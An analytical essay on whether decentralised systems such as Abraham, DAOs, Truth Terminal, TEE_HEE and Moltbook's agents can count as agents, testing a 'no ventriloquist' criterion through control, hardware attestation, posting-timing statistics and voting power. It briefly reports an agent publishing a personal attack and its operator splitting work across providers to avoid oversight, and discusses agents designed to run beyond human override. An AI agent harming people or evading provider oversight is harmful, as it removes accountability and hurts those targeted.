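# Can a decentralised system with no single author be an agent? The "no ventriloquist" test

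## What does the "no ventriloquist" test claim?

Agency is the capacity to act rather than merely have effects. A person who opens a sluice gate acts in a way that a flood does not, though philosophers disagree about exactly what makes the difference. The question is harder for decentralised systems, in which many parties share the operation or the decisions and none can settle the outcome alone. Such a system can keep producing pictures, payments or messages after its builders have left, and nobody can identify a person who decided on any one of them. Some builders conclude that the system acts for itself.

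That conclusion rests on a comparison with a ventriloquist's dummy, which seems to talk although the words come from the performer. If the performer left and the talking carried on, the words would seem to belong to the dummy. Under the "no ventriloquist" test, a system's outputs are its own if it runs without its creators and no one person controls what it produces. This wording is reconstructed from arguments of this kind, since no published source appears to state the test under that name.

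### Kogan's Abraham

Gene Kogan, an artist who trained as a machine-learning engineer, has argued this way about Abraham, a picture-making program he conceived in 2017. His *Artist in the Cloud* (2019) proposed that Abraham should become an "autonomous artificial artist" and set three criteria. Abraham must be autonomous, acting independently of its authors; original, with a creativity that does not derive from any of them; and unique, so that nobody can replicate it.

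Kogan was thinking of older art programs, including AARON, which Harold Cohen worked on all his life, and Simon Colton's Painting Fool. These depended on expert programming by one or a few people, so Kogan thought it more accurate to describe each as a human artist automating his own process. He proposed that a crowd make the program instead, with many contributors supplying private images to train a generative model, a program that learns from examples to produce new ones. The network would hold the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so that no participant could access them, and every request for a picture would have to pass through the whole network. In the poster version of *Artist in the Cloud*, Kogan described two ways of doing this. One breaks each calculation into pieces that mean nothing separately. The other gives whole layers of the model to different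 parties, which requires less communication but provides less privacy.

Abraham's design relies on secrecy for uniqueness and on the crowd for originality. Kogan argued separately for autonomy, on the grounds that no participant's actions suffice to dictate what Abraham produces, because the output is a non-linear function of everyone's actions together. The poster adds "We claim this constitutes autonomy" and supports the claim by analogy with termite mounds and beehives, where a separate intelligence seems to emerge from many small agents. The poster's entry for experimental results is "None yet".

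A working program existed by November 2022, but Kogan did not think it met his standard. In C/Change's *Between Art and Engineering*, an interview from that month, he called Abraham "just a program that we're working on" and hoped it would one day feel out of his control. He compared other people's AI artists to "the dummy on the ventriloquist arm" and thought decentralisation was a way to do better.

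### Blockchains, DAOs and language-model agents

Kogan took the idea from Ethereum, a blockchain. A blockchain is a network of computers that jointly keep a record and run programs, called smart contracts, and check each other's work against shared rules. *Sovereign Agents* (2026) stresses that users need not rely on any single operator to get a correct result, and that a smart contract can hold assets and make payments without human intervention. The network guarantees that a program runs as written, but not that the program is a good one or that the project around it is as decentralised as it looks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that many cryptocurrency projects are decentralised only in name.

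In a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, members vote on decisions and programs on a blockchain, called smart contracts, carry them out. Members typically hold tokens that carry voting rights. If enough of them back a proposal to pay an artist, the smart contract releases the money without a treasurer's signature. Ledger's *Sealing the Covenant* (2025), a podcast page from a cryptocurrency hardware company, traces Abraham to this idea. Kogan had felt that he was the "puppeteer", and a DAO seemed able to gain autonomy through decentralisation.

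A language-model agent is a different kind of system, built around a program that has learned from a large body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. A developer puts this program, the language model, in a loop with other software that supplies a goal and some tools, carries out the commands in the model's reply, and feeds the results back for the next step. An early example, described by Scientific American, is an October 2024 feature that let Anthropic's model Claude move a cursor and click buttons on a user's screen. One such agent on one person's laptop is not decentralised, but builders can also run agents on blockchain infrastructure, and then an argument like Kogan's reappears. *Ode to Tunnel Vision* quotes a paper on Spore.fun, an experiment in which language-model agents issue cryptocurrency tokens and must earn money or face extinction. The paper emphasises that no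 human creator directly controls an agent's behaviour once it has started.

Abraham began a thirteen-year "covenant" on 19 October 2025. The project's *Media Kit* (2025) describes Abraham producing a batch of drafts each day (about eight in one passage, 16 to 32 in another), on which supporters comment before one draft wins. According to Ledger, holders also vote on new training sets and aesthetic directions. Daily production was still under way according to Gene Kogan's website, last updated at the end of July 2026, though this is the maker's own report. The schedule is a little uncertain, because the covenant requires one work every day according to a June 2026 page of his website, but none on Saturdays according to Ledger's page.

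The media kit claims that Abraham already "operates independently of his creators" because community feedback shapes its style. Kogan, its maker, is more cautious, and by his account Abraham is an attempt to build something that would pass the test. In September 2025 he told Seth Goldstein, a partner in the project who interviewed him for the magazine *Right Click Save*, that independence was the goal for the end of the thirteen years. He also hoped that agents like Abraham "won't live on our servers", which implies that they still do, and insisted that "People need to stay in the loop".

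### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the test runs as follows.

1. The system runs without its creators.
2. No one person controls what it produces.
3. Therefore, its outputs are its own.

"Its own" has to mean that the system acted, not merely that it had effects. The conclusion does not follow from the two premises alone. A river runs without a creator and no one person controls its course, yet hardly anyone thinks the river acts. A defender can restrict the test to artefacts whose outputs we would ordinarily attribute to a person, such as pictures, statements or decisions. Even then, the argument needs the further premise that such an output belongs to the system that produced it if no person controls it.

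That premise is open to doubt, because the output might belong to several people jointly, or to nobody. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. If they are right, a system without a ventriloquist is not necessarily a speaker itself, because its output may be sentences that nobody has asserted.

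Kogan's version of premise 2 can be written as *y* = *f*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), where *y* is the output, each *a* is what one contributor does, and *f* is the procedure that combines them. His claim is that no single *a* fixes *y*. This has little to do with non-linearity. Suppose three people each choose a brightness between 0 and 10 and a program uses the average. Someone who picks 10 can guarantee only that the result lies between 3.3 and 10, so no one person fixes the output, even though the function is linear. If the program instead squares the first person's number and ignores the other two, the function is non-linear and the first person alone fixes the output. So the claim that no one suffices rests on how the procedure divides influence, and anything that non-linearity adds has to come through the analogy with hives. The averaging program fully meets Kogan's condition, but few people would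 say it has preferences about brightness.

The formula does not rule out other kinds of control. Two contributors acting together may determine what neither could alone. Somebody also chose *f*, although the formula does not attribute it to any contributor.

People who use the test may be making either of two claims, and one can be true without the other. The sufficiency claim is that any system that runs without its creators and has no controller is an agent. The necessity claim is that a system with a controller cannot be an agent, whatever else is true of it. Kogan's writings contain something close to each. "We claim this constitutes autonomy" is a sufficiency claim, at least if anything autonomous is also an agent. His complaint that other AI artists are dummies because they lack autonomy is closer to the necessity claim. A critic could refute the sufficiency claim with a system that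 passes the test but does not act, and the necessity claim with an agent that acts although someone controls it.

Simon Colton, who made the Painting Fool, seems to reject the sufficiency claim. In *Autonomous Artists, Agency, and Intent*, a builder of painting robots recalls asking him whether their machines were autonomous artists. Colton answered that they might be autonomous but were not artists, because they lacked intent. Many theories of agency likewise look for something inside the system. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), for example, uses "agent" for a system with a certain kind of internal architecture. On such theories, the absence of a ventriloquist could still be evidence about what is inside the system, but it would not be enough to settle whether the system is an agent.

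### Who might be the ventriloquist?

With a real dummy, one performer writes the lines, delivers them and can stop at any moment. In a complex system, different people may do these jobs, and whether premise 2 is true depends on which of the jobs count as ventriloquism.

The composer chooses the words or the picture. The images that Abraham produced in 2021 had many part-composers. Each image came from a text prompt that a member of the early community had submitted, and the prompt became its title, such as "Tower of Babel as circuit board" (Daily.xyz, *Gene Kogan*, 2025). The person who typed that phrase chose the subject and left the lines and colours to the model. For such mixed cases, *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* proposes that a communication technology becomes an author only if it does more than shape human messages, either by creating messages with original meanings of its own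 or by contributing substantially to them.

An operator steers the outputs while the system runs, without necessarily composing any of them. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* concerns MJ Rathbun, a language-model agent that published an attack on the blog's author. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and said it was a social experiment. The operator had told the agent to act as an autonomous scientific coder and had switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything it was doing. An outsider might have thought no one was behind the system. Abraham's voters are also operators, much like those of Botto, another art-making program that token holders steer. Their power is unequal because votes scale with holdings. To keep large holders from dominating, Ledger mentions thresholds and a form of quadratic voting, in which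 each extra vote costs more than the last.

When Kogan called the older art programs extensions of their makers, he was treating design as a kind of ventriloquism, in which the designer fixes in advance how the system will respond. But Abraham has designers too, who decide how votes count, how training works and which draft wins. In *The Poetics of Autopoiesis*, Caldas Vianna (2024) asks whether an artificial entity could create art in a manner completely autonomous from humans. If "completely" rules out human design, no artefact could qualify.

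Finally, a stand-by intervener could override the system but does not. MJ Rathbun's operator was in this position for the six days that the agent kept running after the attack appeared. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* sets a demanding standard for such cases. It holds that while someone can still control a system, nobody can prove that it acts freely, even if that person promises not to interfere. Others favour keeping some control. *Trustless Autonomy* (2025), a study of AI agents that run on decentralised infrastructure, recommends flexible fail-safes so that people have good reason to trust the agents.

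Premise 2 is easy to satisfy if it excludes only composers and operators. A lottery machine satisfies it, because nobody chooses or steers the numbers. If the premise also excludes designers and anyone standing by to intervene, probably no built system satisfies it, and Abraham certainly does not while it runs on its makers' servers.

### Three senses of autonomy

The argument looks stronger than it is because "autonomy" can mean three things. In the first sense, a system is autonomous if it runs unattended. Allen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose program reads the sensors and stops the car at a stop sign. Nobody intervenes, but the program carries out the user's intention that the car stop.

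In the second sense, a system is autonomous if no outside controller directs it. Bitcoin is a fair example. People wrote its rules and run its machines, but no head office can order the network to reverse a payment. This is roughly the kind of autonomy that attracted Kogan to DAOs. He told Goldstein that the question in 2017 had been whether one could make a system that was "autonomous, unstoppable, and unbreakable".

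The third sense is self-government, in which an agent directs itself by its own aims. A painter who abandons a profitable style because she no longer thinks it worth pursuing is autonomous in this way, even if her landlord, dealer and teacher still influence her. A system could be unattended and uncontrolled without having any aims of its own.

Premise 1 gives autonomy in the first sense and adds that the makers are permanently gone. Premise 2 gives autonomy in the second sense. The conclusion needs something much closer to the third, and an argument that uses the same word for all three can move from the first two to the third without justifying the change. Kogan's 2019 design, with its secret weights and many contributors, is a plan for removing a controller. His 2025 hope that agents will "decide which books to read" is about self-government, and dividing up the weights does not by itself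 give a system any preference about books.

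## How can anyone tell whether a person is behind the output?

The test's second premise, that no one person controls what the system produces, is partly a factual claim, and onlookers can get it wrong. People who read MJ Rathbun's attack on the Shamblog's author could not see the operator who had set the agent up. There are at least three ways to check. Hardware can certify which program is running and who holds its passwords. Traces in a system's behaviour may reveal when a person stepped in. If the system runs on votes, the distribution of votes shows how often a single voter decides the result. Each check misses some kinds of control, so a system can pass one while somebody is still steering it.

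### Truth Terminal and TEE_HEE

Truth Terminal is an account on the social network X that publishes text from a language model. Andy Ayrey, a researcher, made the model by fine-tuning Llama 70b, an open model, on conversations with a modified version of Anthropic's Claude Opus. In October 2024, cryptocurrency traders created a token called GOAT in response to the account's posts. Truth Terminal's allocation of tokens came to be worth more than a million dollars, and some people called it the first AI millionaire.

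Ayrey had considerable influence over what Truth Terminal wrote. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview for the Collective Intelligence Project, Agnew introduces him as its "human operator", and Ayrey explains that he selects among branches of the model's text. A language model can continue the same passage in many ways. Ayrey picks promising continuations, has the model continue from there, and repeats the process. This gives him more control than it might seem to, because even without writing anything, someone who picks one of four continuations at each of five points has chosen one of 1,024 possible texts.

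Ayrey also seems to have decided what was posted. According to a note that X users attached to a post in October 2024 (Birdwatch Archive, 2024), the bot writes its own content and its creator curates and posts it. An anonymous note is weak evidence on its own, but this one fits Nous Research's description, in which a person copies the model's text and posts it by hand. If so, premise 2 is false of Truth Terminal, because the model composes and Ayrey operates. Ayrey himself was unsure what to call the agent, telling Agnew that it might be the model, the ideas in it, or the bot.

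Nous Research was bothered that nobody else could tell how much Ayrey did. His followers would see the same account whether he relayed the model's words faithfully or rewrote every one of them. The company calls this the "mechanical turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess-playing machine that had a human player hidden inside.

TEE_HEE, a language-model agent, was an attempt to solve this problem. Builders from Nous Research, Teleport and Flashbots released it on X in 2024. It posted every thirty minutes and could send and receive cryptocurrency. The builders wanted only the agent to have access to its account, so they ran it in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot look into or alter while a program is running. The program created its passwords inside the sealed part and kept them there, so the builders never had a copy.

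Outsiders could check this through remote attestation, in which the chip issues a signed statement about the program it is running. The statement includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the program, which would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single character. Anyone can compute the fingerprint of the published code and compare the two. The signature can be traced to Intel, the chip's manufacturer, so a forger would have to defeat Intel's security. TEE_HEE's statement also named its X account, and the program generated the statement just after resetting the password, which tied the proof to that account.

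A matching fingerprint proves that a particular program is running, unmodified, on genuine hardware. Whether a person controls the output depends on what the program does, and someone has to read the code to find that out. A program that simply published whatever its owner typed would still pass attestation, which would show only that the owner was using that program.

TEE_HEE's builders were open about which parts of the system people could still control, the most important being the language model. The sealed part of the processor held the accounts, the agent's stored memory and the loop that ran it, but the model ran elsewhere. The program reached it through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to language models. Nous Research acknowledges that it was trusting OpenRouter to handle those requests faithfully. A dishonest employee there could have sent back text he had written himself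 and the attestation would still have matched, so it could prove who was able to post to the account but not where the words came from.

The builders had also arranged for account recovery. Seven days after launch, the program would reveal the passwords to its administrator, who could then take the account back or hand it to another AI. This was in the published code, so a careful reader of the attestation would have learned that the agent's exclusive control was due to last a week. TEE_HEE also ran on a single machine that the builders could switch off, which would have let them prevent further posts but not dictate one. X could have done much the same by suspending the account. Attestation cannot settle whether an unused power to override makes someone a ventriloquist, because that depends on what counts as control.

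Nous Research goes further, concluding that an AI without an attestation of this kind is "just a sophisticated puppet". That seems to confuse being independent with being able to prove it. If Ayrey had set up a script to publish whatever the model wrote and then lost his passwords, nobody would have been choosing Truth Terminal's posts, even though no outsider could have verified this. Nous Research partly concedes this by saying that Truth Terminal may have a "freedom-loving parent". The slogan works better as advice to onlookers, who have good reason to withhold belief when people are trading tokens based on the story.

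### Posting rhythm on Moltbook

Attestation has to be in place before the system starts. Without it, an observer has to infer from the system's behaviour whether a person was behind it. The largest attempt to do this concerns Moltbook, a forum that opened in late January 2026 and where only AI agents were supposed to post. Within days, agents were discussing their own consciousness, announcing a religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. News coverage presented this as a sign of emerging machine intelligence.

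Researchers have differed over how far to trust the agents-only rule. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) takes it at face value and describes a society with no human users in the loop. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) did not check that every account was non-human, so it limits its findings to agent-like text and does not compare human and machine producers.

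*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) collects several good reasons for doubt. The security company Wiz found the forum's database unprotected and learned that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million registered agents, or roughly 88 agents each. The news site 404 Media found that the exposed system let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the forum. A commentary from radio station WBUR (2026) adds that some users had their own bots talk to one another to make a topic more visible.

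This shows that people could speak through the agents and sometimes did, but not how often. Ning Li, of Tsinghua University, tried to find out from the timing of posts. Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes an agent at regular intervals, which on Moltbook were meant to be at least four hours long. At each "heartbeat" the agent reads what is new, decides whether to write anything, and goes dormant again. A person who wants the agent to post something specific can prompt it at any time. Regular posting therefore suggests that the agent is following its schedule, while irregular posting suggests that a person is prompting it between heartbeats.

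Li measured the rhythm of an author's posts with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. If an author's gaps are 3.5, 4, 4 and 4.5 hours, the average is 4 hours and the coefficient is about 0.1. If they are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, the average is still 4 hours, but the standard deviation is 6 hours and the coefficient is 1.5. Li classed authors below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1 as human-influenced, and those in between as mixed.

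The study exists in more than one version, and the results changed as the data grew.

| | Version of 7 February | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 91,792 | 226,938 |
| Comments | 405,707 | 447,043 |
| Agents | 22,020 | 55,932 |
| Posts needed to class an author | 3 | 5 |
| Authors classed | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Mixed | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced | 36.8% | 54.8% |

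The percentages apply only to agents that posted often enough to be classified. These are 17.6% of the agents in the latest version of *The Moltbook Illusion*, which covers the forum's first fourteen days. Li classified 1,510 agents as autonomous, or 2.7% of all agents in the data, and 5,387 as human-influenced, or 9.6%. Nobody knows how the 46,094 agents that posted too rarely would divide.

Some of the change between versions is to be expected, because Li raised the minimum number of posts and watched for longer, and an author who looks regular over three days may not over ten. The change in the supporting evidence is more worrying. In the February version, Li reported that irregular authors were also more likely to post promotional content and to have owners with no followers on X, which suggested that timing reflected a real difference between authors. These associations almost disappeared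 in the larger data set. Li accepts that the method now rests mainly on one event, the forum's shutdown after the security breach.

Li puts the shutdown at 44 hours, although the closing and reopening times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. When the forum reopened, every agent's access had been reset. Among authors who posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li infers that people had come back to reconnect the agents they were operating by hand. But Li also reports that the autonomous share jumped to 47.9% in the days after the restart, and attributes this to scheduled agents resuming first because they needed no reconfiguring. These explanations contradict each other. If every agent needed a person to restore its access, no agent could have returned unaided.

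The shutdown may also have distorted the measure itself. The method, as the paper describes it, discards only gaps shorter than one second, so it would count the shutdown as an ordinary gap between posts. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for two days, went silent for the 44 hours that the forum was down, and then posted every four hours for three more days would have a coefficient above 1.3. The method would class it as human-influenced although nobody had interfered with its schedule. This error is most likely to affect agents that were active before the shutdown and came straight back, so it could account for some of the 87.7%.

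Even without a shutdown, an agent's timing can be irregular when no person is directing its posts. *Autoreflection* (2026), a paper on three early Moltbook agents, agrees with Li that steady timing is a useful sign of automation across a whole population. But it also lists reasons why an agent might post off schedule: replies triggered by mentions, automatic retries after the site limits an agent's requests, a laptop shutting down, and an owner running out of paid-for use of the model. An agent can also wake on time and decide not to post. If it posts at each heartbeat with probability *p*, its coefficient tends towards √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts at half its heartbeats therefore scores about 0.71 and counts as mixed, and only one that posts at more than three-quarters of them counts as autonomous. If an agent posts every hour from nine to five and its owner then closes the laptop for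 the night, the score is higher still, at about 1.8.

In a controlled experiment where the right answers were known, *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) tested ways of telling apart different web-browsing agents, automated crawlers and people. Timing alone was right 85.7% of the time overall but did badly at picking out the humans. Its F1 score for them was 0.542, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. Features of the visitors' behaviour scored a perfect 1, though only under the experiment's conditions. The task was also easier than Li's, since it required identifying what was operating the browser, not who had told it what to do.

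Li's finding about the viral posts drew the most attention. Li looked for the first appearance of six themes and concludes that four were probably human in origin and that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. The first accounts to post about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion all had irregular timing. The first anti-human manifesto came from an account in the mixed class, with a coefficient of 0.88, but Li attributed the theme to people because it fell from 0.43% of posts before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards. The habit of writing about "my human" came from Moltbook itself, which suggested in its instruction file that agents share something they had helped their human with. The evidence on secret languages was too mixed to determine their origin.

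That result is close to what chance would produce, so the originators' timing hardly distinguishes them from anyone else on the forum. Li could class only four of the six originators by timing. Since 15.3% of classed authors counted as autonomous, four picked at random would include no autonomous author about 51% of the time, and three or more would be human-influenced about 39% of the time.

The other evidence has problems too. Posts about "my human" fell almost fourfold after the shutdown, which Li attributes to a disruption in the platform's automated suggestions. If a theme can fade for that reason, the fading of the anti-human posts does not show that people were behind them. Li also identified each theme by keywords, and those for consciousness included "awareness" and "existence". The earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, which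 may have had little to do with what later went viral. Li thought the post was sophisticated enough to suggest that a person had written it carefully, but language models can easily write such posts. Stewart's tracing of screenshots is better evidence because he started from the items that had spread, though it covers only some of them.

Li also asked how long a person's influence lasts once agents start replying to one another. If it fades quickly, a conversation that a person started might soon become the agents' own. In the February version of the paper, human influence has a half-life of 0.65 reply levels, which would mean more than half of it is gone by the first reply. The latest version gives 0.58 levels for threads started by human-influenced authors and 0.72 for threads started by autonomous ones.

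Li fitted these later half-lives to the number of words in each post. In the human-influenced threads, the average fell from 119 words in the opening post to 65 in the first replies and 16 in the replies to those. In the autonomous threads, it went from 67 to 68 to 38. Length is a poor measure of influence. If someone prompts an agent to announce a new religion and another agent replies "Count me in", that short reply is still fully influenced by the prompt. The figures also fit the half-life poorly. With a half-life of 0.58, about 70% of the excess length should disappear at each level, so most of the fall should come at the first step, but the average fell by 54 words and then 49. Since length also drops in threads that supposedly had no human influence to lose, the drop probably reflects how agents write replies. The latest version moves towards this reading and describes the result as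 AI dialogue settling into a common pattern wherever it began.

An agent can look irregular when nobody is interfering, but the reverse error, in which a human-controlled agent looks autonomous, matters more for the "no ventriloquist" test. *Autoreflection* treats regular timing as potentially decisive evidence of automation, and that seems right, since no human user is likely to post exactly on the half-hour, day and night, for a week. But a person can still control much of what an automated agent says. Each OpenClaw agent has a file that sets its personality, tone and interests. An owner could write "argue that humans are obsolete" in that file once, and the agent would then publish anti-human manifestos on a regular schedule every few hours. Li's method would class it as autonomous. Li also notes that a sophisticated operator could imitate a heartbeat by scheduling prompts at regular intervals.

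On Moltbook, a person was apparently behind some comments posted with machine-like timing. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about 32% of those in the early data, almost all on 5 February. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li takes this precision as evidence of a script with a single human controller, but notes that there may have been several operators, and the comments varied more in content than one would expect from a single controller's script. Either way, this inference runs in the opposite direction from the one about heartbeats. Mechanical timing shows that a program posted the comments, but not who decided the program's purpose.

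Li produced the study in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain. The paper also has no sample of posts of known origin, so Li could not measure the method's error rate. At most, the timing data show that many frequent posters did not keep to a simple schedule. It is well established that people were speaking through some of the agents, but the evidence comes mainly from the database leak and the traced screenshots.

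### Counting pivotal votes

Observers have less need to guess from behaviour when a system runs on recorded votes, as a DAO does. The rules set how many votes a proposal needs, and the public record shows how many each account holds. Observers still have to decide how much voting power amounts to control.

A voter is pivotal if changing that one vote, while everyone else's stays the same, would change the result. Take 101 voters with one vote each, where 51 votes carry a proposal. Any given voter is pivotal only if the other 100 split exactly 50 to 50. If each of them votes at random, as if by tossing a coin, the chance of that is

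C(100, 50) / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.08,

where C(100, 50) is the number of ways to choose which 50 of the 100 vote yes. Each voter therefore decides the outcome about 8% of the time, and nobody has more say than anyone else.

Now suppose that there are 100 votes, that one holder has 40 of them, and that sixty others have one each. A proposal still needs 51, so the large holder cannot pass anything alone. But the large holder is pivotal whenever 11 to 50 of the small holders vote yes, because the proposal then passes with the large holder's 40 votes and fails without them. If the small holders vote at random, about 30 of them will be in favour, and the number falls outside that range roughly once in ten million proposals. A small holder is pivotal about once in fifteen million proposals, although the small holders together have 60% of the votes.

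Kogan's version of premise 2 treats these two systems alike, because it requires that no participant be able to fix the output alone, and both systems meet that condition. In the second, 51 small holders acting together can pass a proposal against the large holder's wishes, and 50 can block one. But if they don't act together, the large holder almost always gets the outcome it wants. Anyone applying the test has to say whether "no one person controls" means that nobody can guarantee the result or that nobody usually decides it. The second reading, which is stricter, seems closer to the point of the ventriloquist comparison, since someone who can almost always make the dummy say the intended line is still a ventriloquist.

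The numbers depend heavily on the assumption of random voting. If each of the sixty small holders has a 90% chance of backing a proposal, they usually pass it without the large holder, who is pivotal only about 7% of the time. Among the 101 equal voters, a voter's chance of being pivotal falls from 8% to about 1% if each of the others has a 60% chance of voting in favour. The random case measures the power that the rules give a voter before anyone knows what the others think. To find out who decided the actual votes, one has to look at how people voted.

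A voter can be pivotal without being in charge. When 101 equal voters split 51 to 50, each of the 51 winners was pivotal, but it would be odd to say that each of them controlled the result. One voter may be in control if they are pivotal nearly every time while the rest almost never are.

Low turnout can make a large minority a majority. If the DAO in the second example needs only a majority of the votes cast, the holder with 40 votes wins whenever fewer than forty of the small holders vote. The calculation also covers only the voting, so it misses whoever draws up the options. This matters for art programs such as Botto, whose token holders vote on pictures that the program has already made. Anyone looking for Bitcoin's controllers would have to examine who runs the machines and who maintains the software, because Bitcoin does not settle its payments by token votes.

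A more basic difficulty is that a blockchain records accounts, not people. The holder of 40 votes could move them into 40 accounts with one vote each. The public record would then show 100 equal voters, but one person would still decide almost every vote.

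## Is a system a puppet of whoever designed it or could override it?

Someone could know everything about a system's passwords, prompts and votes and still not know whether it was a puppet, because not every kind of influence makes a system a puppet. A single agent with a controller would refute the necessity claim, but whether such an agent exists depends on what counts as control. A system's operators, its designers and those who could override it have different kinds of influence over it.

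Much of the relevant philosophy concerns moral responsibility, which is easy to confuse with agency. A two-year-old who throws a cup across the room has acted, though nobody would blame her as they would an adult. The philosopher Dennett (2018), in *Nijmegen Lectures October 2018*, attributes a simple kind of autonomy, by which he means self-control, to bacteria, oak trees and ants. Few people would hold an ant morally responsible for what it does. So someone may have acted even if they are not to blame for the action, and many arguments that a person is not to blame assume that the person acted.

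### Operators

Daniel Dennett's *Elbow Room* (1984) defines control this way: A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants B to be in. The pilot of a model aeroplane controls it because she can make it climb, turn or land as she likes. The wind may push the plane about, but it doesn't control the plane, because it doesn't want the plane to be anywhere. Someone who throws a paper aeroplane off a roof causes its whole flight but can't control it after letting go, so causing what something does isn't enough to control it.

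Dennett's *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019) makes the same contrast using remote control and ballistic trajectories. A remote controller needs feedback, because she has to know where the thing is before she can correct its course. If a drone's builders moved all its controls on board, Dennett argues, no agent would control the drone except the drone itself. In a podcast covered by Why Evolution Is True's *Dan Dennett and Sean Carroll on illusions, consciousness, free will* (2020), he takes a similar view of children, who are no longer guided missiles once their parents have launched them.

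The definition concerns what A *can* do, so it covers people who rarely use their power. MJ Rathbun's operator could presumably have prompted the agent to write about almost anything, and so controlled it even on days without a prompt. Control also comes in degrees. The DAO member with 40 of the 100 votes can nearly always decide whether a proposal passes.

Control in this sense does not rule out agency. An officer who can get a soldier to march, dig or shoot controls him, but the soldier does the digging, and he has to understand the order and work out where to put the spade. Courts can convict a soldier for carrying out a plainly unlawful order, which would make little sense if only the officer had acted. An employee who refuses refunds because company policy forbids them is also acting, even if she dislikes the policy. People may have acted even when we excuse them, like the bank employee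 in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage, 2023) who reveals the combination to the vault because criminals are holding his family.

Someone who believes the necessity claim might answer that the soldier has a large part in digging the trench, whereas a ventriloquist produces the words himself instead of ordering the dummy to. A better example for the claim would be something that behaves well even though all the deciding happens elsewhere.

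In *Sense and Content* (1983), Christopher Peacocke imagined a marionette that behaves just as a person would in any circumstances, but a computer on Mars moves its body by radio. The computer works from a vast list of what a typical person with a given history would do in response to a given stimulus. If the marionette steps on your foot and apologises, it has not apologised in the way a person would have.

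The marionette shows that a body can behave faultlessly without being an agent. It is less clear that outside control is the reason, since the body also has nothing inside it that could make a decision. If someone cut the radio link, nothing would control the body, and it would fall over.

Susan Wolf's "perfect android" is a similar case, in which a human programmer settles the android's responses from moment to moment. Wolf thought it would be irrational to resent the android. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*, a set of teaching notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, replies that the android is really a remotely operated vehicle, like those that explore the ocean floor, so resenting it makes sense as a way of resenting its operator. In a variation, the operator is a brain in a vat that sees through the android's cameras and can act only through its motors. Locking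 up the brain while the android roamed free would then be pointless. The brain and the android seem to make up a single agent whose parts are far apart, which suggests that distance doesn't matter in itself. TEE_HEE's language model ran on a different machine from the rest of the program, but that alone doesn't make TEE_HEE a puppet.

Peacocke (1979) also described a man who has his own intentions but no longer carries them out. A neurophysiologist reads the intentions from his brain and decides to produce exactly the nerve impulses needed to realise them. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, reports widespread agreement that the resulting movements are not the man's own actions, because the neurophysiologist decides whether they happen. An implant that reliably did the work of damaged nerves would be different, because it would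 have no intentions and would be part of the equipment with which the man acts. But Buckareff thinks a device could still take away someone's agency if its designer had programmed it to let through only what the designer wanted, since it would then be the designer's proxy.

The man loses his agency because another person's decisions replace his own at the point where he would have acted. An officer's order doesn't do this. If this is the right way to tell the cases apart, the necessity claim is not true of all controllers, only of those who bypass whatever decision-making the system has. A written instruction in an agent's settings file looks more like an order than a nerve impulse, provided the agent has something that deserves to be called decision-making. Someone who intercepts the agent's replies and substitutes others is doing what the neurophysiologist did.

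### Designers and borrowed aims

A machine can run without an operator and still print only words that someone else chose. Ned Block described such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Its programmers write out every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Whenever you type a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It might pass for an intelligent person, but Block concluded that all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers.

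Nobody could build this machine. If you had a thousand sensible things to say at each turn, the programmers would need to prepare for 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, different sequences of twenty remarks, which is far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. But the thought experiment shows how a designer can be a ventriloquist. The programmers wrote every line the machine says, even if they are all dead and nobody, by Dennett's definition, is controlling it while it talks.

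Now suppose an identical table had come about through a freak accident at a memory chip factory. Nobody would have written the lines, but the machine would still only be looking them up. It would be odd if the accident had made it an agent. The machine seems to lack agency because of how it produces its replies, whether or not anyone wrote them.

Most designers choose far less than Block's programmers did. Nobody at Anthropic or Meta wrote Truth Terminal's posts in advance, for example. A separate worry is that a system's aims might belong to its makers even if its particular outputs do not.

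Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean the way thoughts, words and pictures are about things. A shopping list is about milk only because people use the marks on it to mean milk, so its intentionality is derived. John Searle contrasted this with the intrinsic intentionality of someone who wants milk, whose desire is about milk without anyone interpreting it. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he argued that whatever intentionality computers appear to have is in the minds of the people who program and use them.

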